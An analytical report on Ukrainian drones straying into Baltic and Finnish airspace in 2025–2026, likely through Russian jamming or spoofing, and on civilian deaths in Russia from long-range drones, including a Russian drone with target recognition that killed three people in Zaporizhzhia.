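Since August 2025, Ukrainian drones have crashed in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, which are NATO members that border Russia or its ally Belarus. Most were probably heading for Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea when Russian interference with satellite navigation sent them off course. No government appears to have published flight data that would show whether Russia meant to send them into NATO territory.

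### The record since August 2025

In August 2025 a farmer in Tartu County, Estonia, found a crater and pieces of a drone in a field about 80 km from the Russian border. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, Margo Palloson, said it might be a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted from a target in Russia. TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025) described the incident as apparently the first known case of a Ukrainian drone entering the airspace of a country outside the war since March 2022, when a jet-powered Tu-141 flew into Croatia. On the day the drone came down, Ukraine attacked a gas-processing complex at Ust-Luga, a Russian port about 32 km from the Estonian border.

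Many more cases followed in 2026, when Ukraine was attacking the St Petersburg region almost daily. The table lists the main cases in which a drone hit something, crashed or came under fire. Its sources are Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) for the spring, a count by Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), and statements by the Finnish, Latvian and Lithuanian authorities.

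| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Who linked the drone to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Lavysas, Lithuania | Crashed about 30 km from Belarus | Lithuania's prime minister |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia | Hit the chimney of a power plant | Estonia's prime minister |
| 25 March | Krāslava district, Latvia | Crashed | Latvia's prime minister, by implication |
| Late March and April | Kouvola, Luumäki, Parikkala and Iitti, Finland | Four crashed | Finnish police and Border Guard |
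| 31 March | Lake Peipus and near Hammaste, Estonia | Two crashed | Estonia's defence minister |
| 7 May | Rezekne, Latvia | Hit an empty oil tank | Ukraine's foreign minister |
| 19 May | Southern Estonia | A Romanian F-16 shot it down | Estonia's defence minister |
| 14 August | Near Rugāji, Latvia | An Italian fighter shot it down | Latvia's armed forces |
| 24 August | Near Aakre, Estonia | Wreckage turned up, date of crash unknown | Estonia's defence minister |
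| 3 November | Balvi district, Latvia | May have crashed | Nobody for certain, though it looked Ukrainian |
| 11 November | Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | NATO jets fired at it and failed to bring it down | Nobody for certain |

The list is incomplete. By June, Latvia's armed forces had counted seven drone crashes since Russia's full-scale invasion, plus one drone that NATO fighter jets brought down, according to nra.lv's *Kopš Ukrainas kara sākuma Latvijā nogāzušies jau septiņi droni* (2026). That total may include Russian drones.

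Published accounts of these cases mention no injuries, but luck played a part. The drones that reached Finland carried explosives, and only one exploded as it fell, according to the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti's report *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026).

Investigators can identify a drone most reliably when they have wreckage to examine. Without it, even the drone's nationality can be uncertain. On 1 November a drone crossed eastern Latvia and left for Russia. nra.lv's *NBS atklāj, kādu valstu droni "viesojās" Latvijā* (2026) reports that the Latvian armed forces studied their sensor data, consulted Ukraine and concluded that it was most likely a Russian Geran. Two nights later another drone, which appeared to be Ukrainian, entered the same part of the country.

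### The oil tank that brought down a government

The strike at Rezekne did little physical damage. Two drones flew in from Russia on 7 May, and one hit an empty oil storage tank. Although the drones were Ukrainian, Latvia's Foreign Ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and told him that Moscow's war was creating security risks across the region.

Latvians also wanted to know why nobody had stopped the drones. Rezekne is nearly 50 km from the border, about 20 minutes' flight at 150 km/h. The defence minister, Andris Spruds, resigned on 10 May, four months before a parliamentary election, saying he wanted to keep the armed forces out of the political campaign. The Associated Press' *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone* reports that he was forced out over the handling of several incidents and that his party then withdrew its support from the government. Prime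 Minister Evika Silina resigned three days after Spruds.

The crisis was much more about Latvia's air defences than about Ukraine. Silina had responded to the March crash by saying that Ukrainians were repelling attacks on their country. The governments concerned have mostly blamed Russia for the stray drones.

### One drone, three countries

The longest known flight took place on the night of 10–11 November, during a Ukrainian attack that set the port area at Ust-Luga on fire. The drone entered Lithuania from Belarus near the southern town of Druskininkai and may have crossed briefly into Poland, according to Daily Baltic's *Prime minister reports NATO missile debris near Biržai* (2026). It then flew roughly 400 km north through Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia.

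NATO pilots identified the drone by sight near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but held fire because falling wreckage could have hurt someone. Farther north, they tried twice to shoot it down and failed. One missile missed and self-destructed, and its remains fell in Biržai district, Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas told the Lithuanian news agency BNS (*Kariuomenė*, 2026).

In Latvia, fighter jets never had suitable conditions to shoot the drone down without endangering civilians, according to the armed forces' statement in the Latvian Defence Ministry's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*. Latvia's interceptor-drone units were all on the eastern border, and this drone came from the south. Sensors lost contact with it after it left for Estonia.

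Premeneckas said electronic warfare might have diverted the drone from the Ukrainian attack, but he had no confirmation whether it was Ukrainian, Russian or something else. Three weeks later, Herem still had no confirmed explanation for its arrival in Estonia.

The most recent reported case was on 27 November. According to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, a drone briefly entered eastern Latvia, and an interceptor drone went up but returned without establishing the intruder's origin. Estonia also sounded an alert in six counties that morning, during a Ukrainian attack on Russia's neighbouring Leningrad region.

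### What share of the drones stray?

Herem said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia's airspace in 2026 and six had fallen in the country, while Ukraine had used "thousands" against targets in nearby parts of Russia. The table gives rough estimates for Estonia based on these figures, using three possible values for "thousands".

| Drones sent towards targets near Estonia (assumed) | Share that entered Estonian airspace | Share that fell in Estonia |
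|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The true share of northbound drones that stray is higher, because these figures exclude Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, as well as drones that strayed over Russia or fell into the sea. Estonia's radars also detect objects below 100 m only intermittently, and nobody knows when the drone found near Aakre arrived. However, the 39 seem to include the drone of 11 November, which may not have been Ukrainian.

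Incidents can be frequent even if only a small share of drones stray. If each drone independently had a 0.8% chance of entering Estonia, there would be a 55% chance that at least one drone in an attack of 100 would do so.

But the drones didn't stray independently. All 39 that Herem counted strayed on a total of 12 days. If they had strayed on random days between 25 March and 27 November, they would have been spread over about 36 days. Even if Ukraine had attacked the area on only 30 nights, with equal numbers of drones each time, they would have strayed on about 22 of those nights on average. Some attacks were much larger than others, which explains part of the bunching. The remaining bunching suggests that something affected many drones on the same night, such as a powerful jammer, a bad wind forecast or a mistake in a route that several drones shared.

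### Jamming, spoofing, routes and faults

A small navigation error can take a drone across a border if it is flying close to it. Two of the drones that entered Latvia on the night of 10–11 November left after one or two minutes. At 150 km/h they covered 2.5 to 5 km in that time, so they probably got no more than about 2.5 km past the border. A drone without a satellite fix can drift that far in 21 minutes if its wind estimate is wrong by 2 m/s, so these two could have crossed the border without anyone steering them there.

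Jamming alone could also account for some longer incursions. A drone flying 800 km to Ust-Luga at 150 km/h is in the air for more than five hours. With the same wind error of about 2 m/s and no position fix on the way, it would end up 38 km off course, and Estonia is only 32 km from the port. If its route stayed 32 km from the border, the drone that crashed in Tartu County would have needed a wind error of about 6 m/s to end up 80 km past the border. These figures describe bad cases, because they assume that the error pushed the drone west for the whole flight.

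Drift explains the flight of 11 November less well. Druskininkai is about 250 km farther west than Ust-Luga, and the drone kept flying roughly north for hundreds of kilometres, so its engine and steering evidently worked. If it was a Ukrainian drone bound for the ports, its position estimate may have been far off, which spoofing can cause. A mistake in its stored route or a faulty compass could also have sent it off course.

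Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said after the Rezekne strike that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from their targets in Russia. Any defender who spoofs an attacking drone means to divert it from its target, so this is a much weaker accusation than saying that Russian operators chose to send the drones to Latvia.

They could do this crudely without knowing a drone's target. A false position too far east makes a northbound drone steer west, which along much of this border is towards Estonia or Latvia. The diversion is hard to sustain because once the drone leaves the spoofer's range and picks up genuine satellite signals again, it can correct its position and turn back towards its route. A deep incursion therefore requires a long-range false signal or a receiver that doesn't recover.

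A defender who cared only about protecting the port would also have reason to push drones west, because they would then be less likely to fall on Russian soil. The direction is therefore poor evidence of intent. The known cases are also a biased sample, because drones that Russian spoofing pushes east come down in Russia, and people in Estonia and Latvia don't hear about them.

Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that Ukrainian jamming had sent a Russian Gerbera, a cheap drone often used as a decoy, over Lithuania. If he was right, jamming meant only for defence can send an enemy drone into a third country. Russia's jammers around Ust-Luga could have the same effect on Ukrainian drones.

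Some of the drones must have strayed because they malfunctioned, since cheap drones break down. Herem also mentioned "kinetic" interference from Russian air defences, meaning physical damage. A drone with a damaged tail, for example, might fly on in the wrong direction. But separate breakdowns would be spread across the year, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of 39 entries on only 12 days.

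### What evidence would settle it?

Investigators could distinguish between most of these explanations by comparing the route that planners stored before launch with the positions that the satellite receiver reported in flight, if the drone recorded both and the records survived the crash.

| Explanation | Stored route | Positions from the satellite receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Stays outside NATO airspace | Long gaps |
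| Spoofing | Stays outside NATO airspace | Few gaps, but positions that disagree with the drone's motion sensors |
| Route error or deliberate shortcut | Crosses the border | Accurate, and close to the stored route |
| Malfunction or damage | Stays outside NATO airspace | Accurate, but the drone fails to follow its route |

These signs can overlap. For example, a drone might lose its satellite fix for an hour and then accept a false one. Radar tracks and interference reports from nearby aircraft would help investigators work out the order of events.

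Russia clearly has the means to disrupt drones' satellite navigation. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said in August 2025 that Russia was using "very strong GPS jamming and spoofing" near the border. A month earlier, the International Civil Aviation Organization had warned that such interference around the Baltic Sea posed a serious threat to civil aviation. This shows that satellite navigation is unreliable in the region, but it doesn't establish what happened to any particular drone.

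Finland has carried out the most formal investigations. The police investigated the four crashes as possible aggravated negligent endangerment, and the Border Guard as possible territorial violations. Demokraatti reports that they concluded the drones were not aimed at Finland, and that the weather and strong satellite interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland had contributed to the drones going off course. A prosecutor then closed the investigations, according to *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026), from the Finnish news agency STT.

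That is good evidence against a planned route over Finland. It doesn't show whether the drones were jammed or spoofed, because "interference" covers both, or whether Russia wanted them to cross the gulf. Bad weather makes simple drift more plausible, since strong winds are harder to forecast accurately.

Latvia and Estonia have published less specific findings. Latvia's armed forces said the drone shot down on 14 August had entered from Belarus, most likely because of Russian electronic warfare. They withheld its model to avoid affecting Ukraine's operations, according to the Latvian Defence Ministry's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts*. Herem left more possibilities open, including human or technical errors in setting the routes. No investigation appears to have released a flight log. All of these governments support Ukraine, so they have a reason to keep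 its navigation methods secret.

### Russia's charge that the Baltic states lend their airspace

Russia says the flights are deliberate. Its envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Estonia lets Ukraine use its airspace to attack northwestern Russia, according to the state outlet Vesti (Nikolaev, 2026, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*). On 19 May, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service said that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic countries, that Ukrainian personnel were already in Latvia, and that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution".

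Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, called this a lie. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Ukraine had every right to strike Russian military targets but that Estonia had not permitted the use of its airspace. Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not deliberately plan routes through the country, and Herem says the surviving parts of the drones contain no evidence that it did.

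Meduza found no independent confirmation of Russian claims that the Baltic states and Finland let Ukraine use their airspace. The intelligence service said modern surveillance could pinpoint a launch site, but the Associated Press report on its statement gives no launch location.

The pattern of flights also fits poorly with the charge that Estonia opened its airspace as a corridor. Only one or two drones in a hundred entered it, far fewer than should have if it were a corridor, and most of those stayed only minutes. NATO fighters have shot down at least three drones over Estonia and Latvia, which would be odd if the drones had permission to enter. On 11 November, Latvian sensors also tracked three drones that approached the border, turned before reaching it and continued north inside Russia. This fits a planned route on the Russian side, although it could also have been a late correction.

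Much of this evidence comes from the governments that Russia accuses. It doesn't rule out that a Ukrainian planner once took a shortcut through NATO airspace, or that some routes deliberately run close to the border, which Estonia has openly complained about. A drone on such a route can be authorised to fly only over Russia and Ukraine and still end up over Estonia after a modest error.

### Why didn't their cameras keep them on course?

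A drone that finds its position by matching the ground to a map should be able to detect a false satellite position. It seems odd that Ukrainian drones keep straying, since they have had such systems since at least 2025. No government has said whether the drones it recovered carried working navigation cameras, so the explanations below are inferences.

Many of the drones probably lack autonomous navigation equipment. Vermeer's camera module is expensive, and it is unclear how many drones carry it. Cheaper systems exist, but older drones may still be in use, and planners may save the better equipment for harder targets.

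Only a small share of the drones stray, so visual navigation could still be working well on thousands of flights. Suppose Ukraine sent 5,000 drones towards targets near Estonia and half of them had cameras that worked perfectly. If all 39 strays came from the other half, only 1.6% of the drones without cameras entered Estonia. The drones that arrive in NATO countries are the ones whose navigation failed, so they are not a representative sample.

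A drone with a camera may still rely too heavily on its satellite receiver. A receiver locked onto a false signal may report that its position is accurate to 5 m. If the position from camera matching is accurate to 10 m, a navigation filter gives the satellite position 80% of the weight. A false position 500 m to the east then shifts the combined estimate 400 m east. Well-designed software would reject a satellite position that suddenly differed this much from the camera's, but might accept one that drifted away slowly.

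The region is also difficult to navigate by camera. The routes to the ports pass forests, bogs and large lakes, which have few distinct features to match with satellite images, and a drone that has strayed over the Gulf of Finland has only water below it. Several drones came down in Finland and Estonia in late March, when snow and ice can hide features that appear in the images. The Finnish investigators' mention of the weather is consistent with cloud blocking a camera, although they may have meant only the wind.

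Flying low makes this worse because the camera sees less of the ground. Pevkur said the drones fly very low to avoid Russian detection. At 50 m, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip only 58 m wide, which in a forest may contain nothing but trees.

Most of the stray drones seem most likely to have lacked navigation cameras, because that explanation doesn't require a system to fail. The governments holding the wreckage could easily check this. If most of the recovered drones had cameras, the software and the landscape would become the most likely causes.

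### What the governments and NATO changed

The main military change is that NATO jets now shoot at the drones. The Romanian F-16 fired on 19 May because of the drone's trajectory, Pevkur told the Associated Press. Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026) reports that an Italian fighter shot down the drone near Rugāji in August while Ukraine was attacking Russian ports. The failures over Lithuania in November show how much this depends on conditions. A pilot has to find a small, slow aircraft at night and then decide whether the missile and wreckage would endanger people below more than the drone would. Over Kaunas, the commanders decided that the missile and wreckage were the greater danger.

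Latvia has put interceptor drones on its eastern border. In the November cases, it used them mostly for observation. On 1 November, one followed the probable Geran until the Geran left for Russia. The interceptor then self-destructed on command, and residents heard the explosion. On 3 November, two more took off from separate positions and gave the armed forces their first view of the intruder. None of these interceptors is reported to have destroyed its target, but better identification is valuable when a drone could be Russian or Ukrainian.

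The countries also warn people sooner and more widely. On 11 November, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia issued alerts telling people to take shelter, and Finland temporarily restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland, according to Reuters' *Baltic Nations, Finland Issue Drone Warnings Amid Russia-Ukraine Strikes* (2026). Such precautions can disrupt travel. Helsinki Airport stopped operating for several hours on 15 May, though the Finnish armed forces later said that no drone had entered the country's airspace.

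Pevkur said in May that Estonia had also repeatedly told Ukraine to keep its drones' routes as far from NATO territory as possible. Heorhii Tykhyi, a Ukrainian Foreign Ministry spokesman, apologised that month for the incident and said that experts from the two countries were working on ways to prevent more. Drones kept entering Estonia until at least late November. Nobody has published how many flew past each month, so it is impossible to tell whether the share that strayed has fallen.

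The port of Ust-Luga is 32 km from the Estonian border, which limits how far from Estonia attacking drones can be routed. Approaching from the east would keep them farther from Estonia on the way in, but the longer flight over Russia would give air defences more time to shoot at them and navigation errors more time to grow.

Estonia and Latvia still have gaps in drone detection. After the crash in Tartu County in 2025, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, promised layered air defences that would include a "drone wall". More than a year later, Herem said that Estonia still needed more radars and acoustic sensors, which pick up the sound of a drone's engine, and that Latvia had a somewhat better picture of its airspace. On 24 October, the Ukrainian outlet DSnews reported, wreckage was found in Latvia's Alūksne district from a drone that had apparently entered the country six days earlier.

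Estonia already has weapons that can destroy drones, but Herem said that keeping them ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people serving all year. The country could partially mobilise to find those people if it faced a military threat, but Herem does not think it reasonable to call up reservists in peacetime for drones that mostly leave within minutes.

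## What goes wrong when a drone hits civilians inside Russia?

Ukrainian drones have killed people in Russia, whereas published accounts of the stray flights into NATO countries mention no injuries. Long-range attacks probably killed more than 100 civilians in Russia in the first ten months of 2026. A drone can kill civilians because it missed its target, because air defences brought it down over a town, or because it hit the target its planners chose. Public evidence rarely shows which. The accounts of the attacks described below don't establish that autonomous guidance caused any of the deaths.

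### How many civilians have died?

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) totals the casualties in Russian authorities' statements about individual incidents in October 2026, which come to at least 59 deaths and 402 injuries in Russia and at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The mission could not verify the vast majority of these cases because it lacks access and independent sources. It could confirm only 12 deaths in occupied territory that month.

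Two other groups publish longer series. The Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), an investigative group, tracks civilian casualties on both sides of the front, and Bloomberg Economics keeps a separate count from open sources. The table excludes occupied Ukraine. It combines CIT's 2025 report, as summarised in Meduza's *Peace talks were supposed to save lives in Ukraine* (2026), with the figures Merenyasheva (2026) gives in *За 2026 год от обстрелов уже погибли в два раза больше гражданских* for the independent Russian outlet IStories.

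| Civilian deaths in Russia | Regions near the front | Other regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIT, 2025 | 219 | 54 | 273 |
| CIT, January–October 2026 | 427 | 156 | 583 |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2025 | 219 | 50 | 269 |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 to early November | 380 | 107 | 487 |

For CIT, the regions near the front are Belgorod, Bryansk and Kursk, which all border Ukraine. Bloomberg Economics may draw the line differently.

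The totals cover every kind of weapon, including artillery and the short-range drones that pilots fly across the border. CIT attributed 2,017 (86%) of the 2,345 deaths and injuries in Russia in 2025 to drones, but did not separate long-range drones from short-range ones. The "other regions" column is the best available substitute for a separate count of long-range drone deaths. Short-range weapons can't reach most of those regions and Ukraine has few missiles, so long-range drones probably caused most of the 107 to 156 deaths there in 2026. Long-range drones must also have caused some of the deaths near the front, but these figures don't count those separately.

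That is about 11 to 16 deaths a month. Ukraine launched roughly 7,000 drones at Russia in March 2026, so a typical month may have had about two deaths for every thousand drones. This estimate is rough because the launch count comes largely from Russian claims.

CIT relies mainly on officials' statements and warns that it can't verify every attack. The UN total for October is close to CIT's average of 58 deaths a month, but the two counts share many official sources, so their agreement doesn't confirm either. Officials might leave out deaths at military factories, or blame Ukraine for deaths that Russian weapons caused. CIT attributes all 18 aerial bomb casualties on the Russian side in 2025 to bombs dropped by Russian aircraft.

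Some Russian figures are much higher. Vedomosti's *С апреля по июнь из-за атак ВСУ погибли 422 мирных жителя России* (2026) reports 422 civilian deaths from April to June alone. CIT's highest monthly count in 2026 was 122, in August, so its total for any three months that year is at most 366. Vedomosti's figure may include deaths in occupied Ukraine, which Moscow treats as Russian territory.

### Five causes that look alike from the ground

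A resident whose building is on fire usually can't tell whether the drone was lost, damaged or on target. The table lists the main explanations.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation error: the drone drifted | An intact drone comes down far from any plausible target, with no air-defence fire nearby | The position that its computer had calculated |
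| Jamming or spoofing near the target | Several drones miss the same site, and phones or cars nearby lose their satellite position | Whether the drone still had a satellite fix, and whether the fix was false |
| Interception: a gun, missile or another drone damaged it | Video of gunfire, a burning or tumbling drone, holes in the wreckage, parts of a missile | Where the drone would otherwise have gone |
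| Mistaken recognition: software picked the wrong object | A late turn towards something that resembles the target, and recognition software in the wreckage | Which object the software had selected |
| Accurate hit: planners chose the wrong target, or civilians were too close | Several drones hit the same spot, or one dives on a plausible target | What the planners knew |

These causes can combine. Jamming might push a drone over a housing estate, where a gun crew then shoots it down.

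Video of a drone's last seconds is most useful for identifying an interception. A drone that tumbles, burns or loses a wing is no longer under control. A steady dive under power shows that the drone was still steering, but not that it was aiming at the building it hit. If its position estimate is 800 m off, it dives just as steadily at a point 800 m from its target. Video of a steady dive is therefore consistent with a navigation error, spoofing, mistaken recognition or an accurate hit.

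Wreckage can show damage from a shell or missile, unless the warhead exploded and destroyed the evidence. Investigators may also find a camera or computer, which would show the drone's capabilities, but only stored data can show what it did on that flight.

The time and place of air-defence fire also help show whether falling debris caused the damage. If a drone breaks up 500 m above the ground, the pieces take about 10 seconds to fall. At 150 km/h they travel at most about 420 m in that time, and air resistance shortens the distance. If the only gunfire was 5 km away, falling pieces are a poor explanation. But a drone that loses its engine and keeps its wings could glide for several kilometres.

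The distance from the impact to a plausible target is easier to measure but harder to interpret. A drone that loses its satellite fix 10 km from a refinery needs about four minutes to reach it, and in that time a wind estimate wrong by 2 m/s puts the drone 480 m off course. A hit on a house a few hundred metres from the refinery fence therefore fits jamming well, but it also fits interception, because defenders put their guns around the refinery.

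In a large industrial city, a house may also be close to a target by coincidence. If a city of 300 square kilometres has ten evenly spread sites that Ukraine might attack, about 10% of the city lies within 1 km of one of them, and more than 90% could lie within 3 km. In such a city, a plausible target 3 km from the house is almost no evidence that the drone was heading for that target.

Large databases don't resolve the problem. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The war across Russia* (2025) used a language model to extract military events from online posts, and kept only incidents that at least two sources reported. It found that an average of about 11 drones a day crashed or hit their targets in Russia in 2025, while air defences shot down another nine. The first figure combines misses and hits because a short post about an explosion often gives no way to tell which happened.

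### Voronezh and Volgograd: what officials call debris

The clearest official account of falling wreckage comes from Voronezh, a city of just over a million people about 250 km from the Ukrainian border. The Pioneer's *Drone attack on Voronezh in Russia kills 1 person, wounds 3* reports that, according to the regional governor, Alexander Gusev, a young woman died in intensive care after drone debris fell on a house. The attack also damaged a high school and more than ten apartment blocks and private houses. Gusev said air defences had shot down 17 drones over the city.

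If each drone carried a 50 kg warhead, intercepting all 17 could have brought 850 kg of warheads down on the city. Some may have exploded in the air, but at least one probably reached the ground intact. Interception is therefore a good explanation for the woman's death, although this depends on the governor's account being accurate.

Officials have a reason to blame debris, because it implies that the air defences worked. After an attack on the Volgograd region in November 2025, for example, the governor, Andrei Bocharov, said that debris had started a fire at an "industrial site" in the district that contains Volgograd's oil refinery, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Killed, Power Plant and Refinery Hit by Overnight Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). The Ukrainian military said it had struck the refinery. Both could be describing the same fire, and each side had an interest in its own version.

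During that attack, shrapnel killed a 48-year-old man in a 24-storey apartment building. The shrapnel could have come from the drone's warhead or from a shell or missile that defenders fired at it. A 24-storey building is about 70 m tall, so a drone flying low to avoid radar could also have hit it while on course. Fragments from the man's flat could help to identify the weapon, but they would be less useful for explaining why a drone was there.

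### Khimki, Nizhnekamsk and St Petersburg: what was the target?

In May 2026 a drone hit a house in Khimki, just northwest of Moscow, and killed a woman who lived there. Two men died in the village of Pogorelki, 10 km north of the capital. AP's *At least 4 people killed* cites the regional governor, Andrei Vorobyov, for all three deaths. Vorobyov described a drone, rather than debris, hitting the woman's home, which makes it somewhat more likely that the drone was intact. It could still have been off course, jammed or damaged.

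Vorobyov also said the attack had damaged "infrastructure", without naming it. Russia has a military reason to withhold such details, since Ukraine could use them to learn which drones got through. But without them, outsiders can't measure how far the houses were from the nearest target.

The much deadlier attack on Nizhnekamsk in August 2026 killed 13 people and injured 78, according to local authorities cited in *Ukrainian drone attack on an oil hub deep inside Russia kills 13*. The city, 1,200 km east of the Ukrainian border, has about 240,000 people, two oil refineries and a petrochemical plant. Ukraine's military said it had hit a refinery. Russian officials did not say what the drones were aimed at.

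Where each person died is better evidence of the cause than the death toll alone or any statement about the drones' technology. If the victims worked at a targeted refinery, the drones may have hit their intended target, and the deaths would follow from the choice of target. If the victims were at home several kilometres away, a miss or an interception would be more likely.

At about the same time, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the campaign was meant to force Vladimir Putin to negotiate and that Russians would increasingly feel the war at home, the German broadcaster DW reported. The remark shows that pressure on life inside Russia is part of the plan, and that planners may accept targets close to cities. It isn't evidence that Ukraine aims at homes, because burning refineries and fuel shortages would make Russians feel the war without any attack on housing.

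According to Meduza's *In pictures* (2026), an attack on St Petersburg two months later damaged an oil terminal, an oil depot and an electrical substation. These are typical targets of the campaign, but the drones also damaged an addiction treatment hospital, apartment buildings and dozens of cars. One person died and 15 others were injured in the city and the surrounding region.

The damage to the oil sites suggests that many of the drones navigated well. There is no apparent military reason to attack an addiction hospital, so a miss or an interception is a more plausible explanation than a deliberate strike. It is harder to tell why the attack hit a warehouse of the online retailer Ozon and a data centre of the internet company VK. Planners might have chosen either one for its economic value, or a drone might have come down there on its way to the port.

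To blame autonomous guidance for a death in any of these places, investigators would need evidence that the drone carried recognition software and that the software selected the object the drone hit. Ukrainian investigators say they have such evidence for a Russian drone.

### The Russian drone at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings on 24 August in Kramer's article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

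Ukrainian officials and drone experts said people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software was meant to use automatic target recognition to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the Ukrainians believe nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer used in the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its stored terrain images and its code, which they said listed the types of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

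The missing antennas and radio silence are strong evidence that no human was piloting the drone. They don't show that the software chose a target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The computer and terrain images don't show this either, since visual navigation uses both. Only the list of object types distinguishes target recognition from ordinary terrain matching, and the public can't independently check the Ukrainian experts' account of that list.

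Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the Russian tests and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. There is therefore good independent evidence of the hardware in similar drones, but much weaker evidence of the software in the drone that killed them.

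The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near a petrol station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killed civilians, which is reasonable if the Ukrainian account is right. The reported crash was a failure to avoid an obstacle, and a drone diving on coordinates could have hit the same wall, so the deaths don't show that the software mistook a person or a building for a tank.

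People put civilians in danger before the flight by choosing to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia had been aiming its tests at pumps and propane tanks there, as well as at military recruitment centres. Even if the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have exploded at a fuel tank on a site that civilians use. The headline's phrase "guided entirely by AI" is accurate at most for the flight after launch.

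The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukrainian forces were running similar tests in occupied Crimea, using systems that select targets by themselves. As of late August, no deaths had been reported from those tests.

### Does onboard vision spare civilians?

Supporters of such systems argue that a weapon with a camera can correct its course and choose before it strikes, while an artillery shell lands wherever it falls. The argument about correcting drift is sound for drones that reach the target area. If errors are random and equally likely in every direction, the share of drones that land more than a distance R from the aim point is

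share = e^(−R² / 2σ²)

where σ is the typical error along each axis, north–south and east–west. Suppose the nearest homes are 500 m from a fuel tank.

| Typical error along each axis | Share landing more than 500 m away |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 46% |
| 200 m | 4% |
| 100 m | About 4 in a million |

Cutting the error from 400 m to 100 m almost eliminates these misses. Real systems would do worse, because a false match can cause a large error that this formula doesn't include.

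But better guidance has little effect on where drones land once air defences have shot them down. Suppose 100 drones attack a refinery inside a city and air defences shoot down 85. With a typical error of 400 m, about 7 of the remaining 15 land more than 500 m from their aim point, so 92 drones in total come down somewhere other than the refinery. Perfect guidance would reduce that number by only 8%, to 85.

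The benefit is larger if the defenders shoot most of the drones down over open country. If only 5 of the 85 downed drones fall on the city, but all 7 that miss their targets land there, perfect guidance cuts the number that land among homes from 12 to 5. The protection that onboard vision gives civilians therefore depends partly on where Russia places its guns.

Better accuracy may also make planners more willing to attack targets near civilians. A depot surrounded by apartment blocks might be too risky to attack with an error of 400 m but acceptable with an error of 20 m. Each drone would then be less likely to miss, but a miss or a shoot-down would be more likely to kill civilians.

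The casualty figures show no clear improvement so far. Between 2025 and 2026, deaths away from the front roughly doubled in Bloomberg Economics' count and nearly tripled in CIT's, although the 2026 figures don't cover the whole year. Monthly launches more than doubled between July 2025 and March 2026, so deaths per drone may have stayed about the same or risen. This is weak evidence against the technology, because Ukraine was also attacking more distant targets, Russia was adding air defences, and nobody has published how many of the drones had cameras.

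CIT argues that harm to civilians depends far more on how forces choose to use weapons than on the weapons' design. It cites figures showing that in 2025 drones killed or injured 8,560 people in Kyiv-controlled parts of Ukraine and 2,017 in Russia, and concludes that Ukraine probably uses drones more carefully. The comparison mixes short-range and long-range drones, so it can't establish how careful planners are with deep strikes. The point about choices does fit the Zaporizhzhia case, where people sent a drone to a petrol station even though it had a camera.

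A camera could also protect people more directly if software aborted the dive when it detected a bus or a crowd. Developers would have to train the detector to find things to avoid as well as things to attack, and the drone would need somewhere safer to crash. The Ukrainian description of the Zaporizhzhia software mentions only objects to attack.

### Does it add a new kind of error?

Target recognition adds the risk that a drone will select the wrong building and steer into it, correcting its course all the way down. A drone that drifts off course lands more or less at random, and may well hit a road or an empty yard. If buildings cover a fifth of the ground, it has about a one-in-five chance of hitting one. Each recognition error may therefore be more dangerous than a case of drift, even if such errors are rarer.

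Target-recognition errors are also more likely to repeat than navigation errors. Wind and sensor errors differ from drone to drone, so drones that drift tend to scatter. But twenty drones with the same software, approaching from the same side in the same light, may all pick the same wrong object. An investigator could mistake the result for an accurate attack, because several hits on one building normally suggest that planners chose it.

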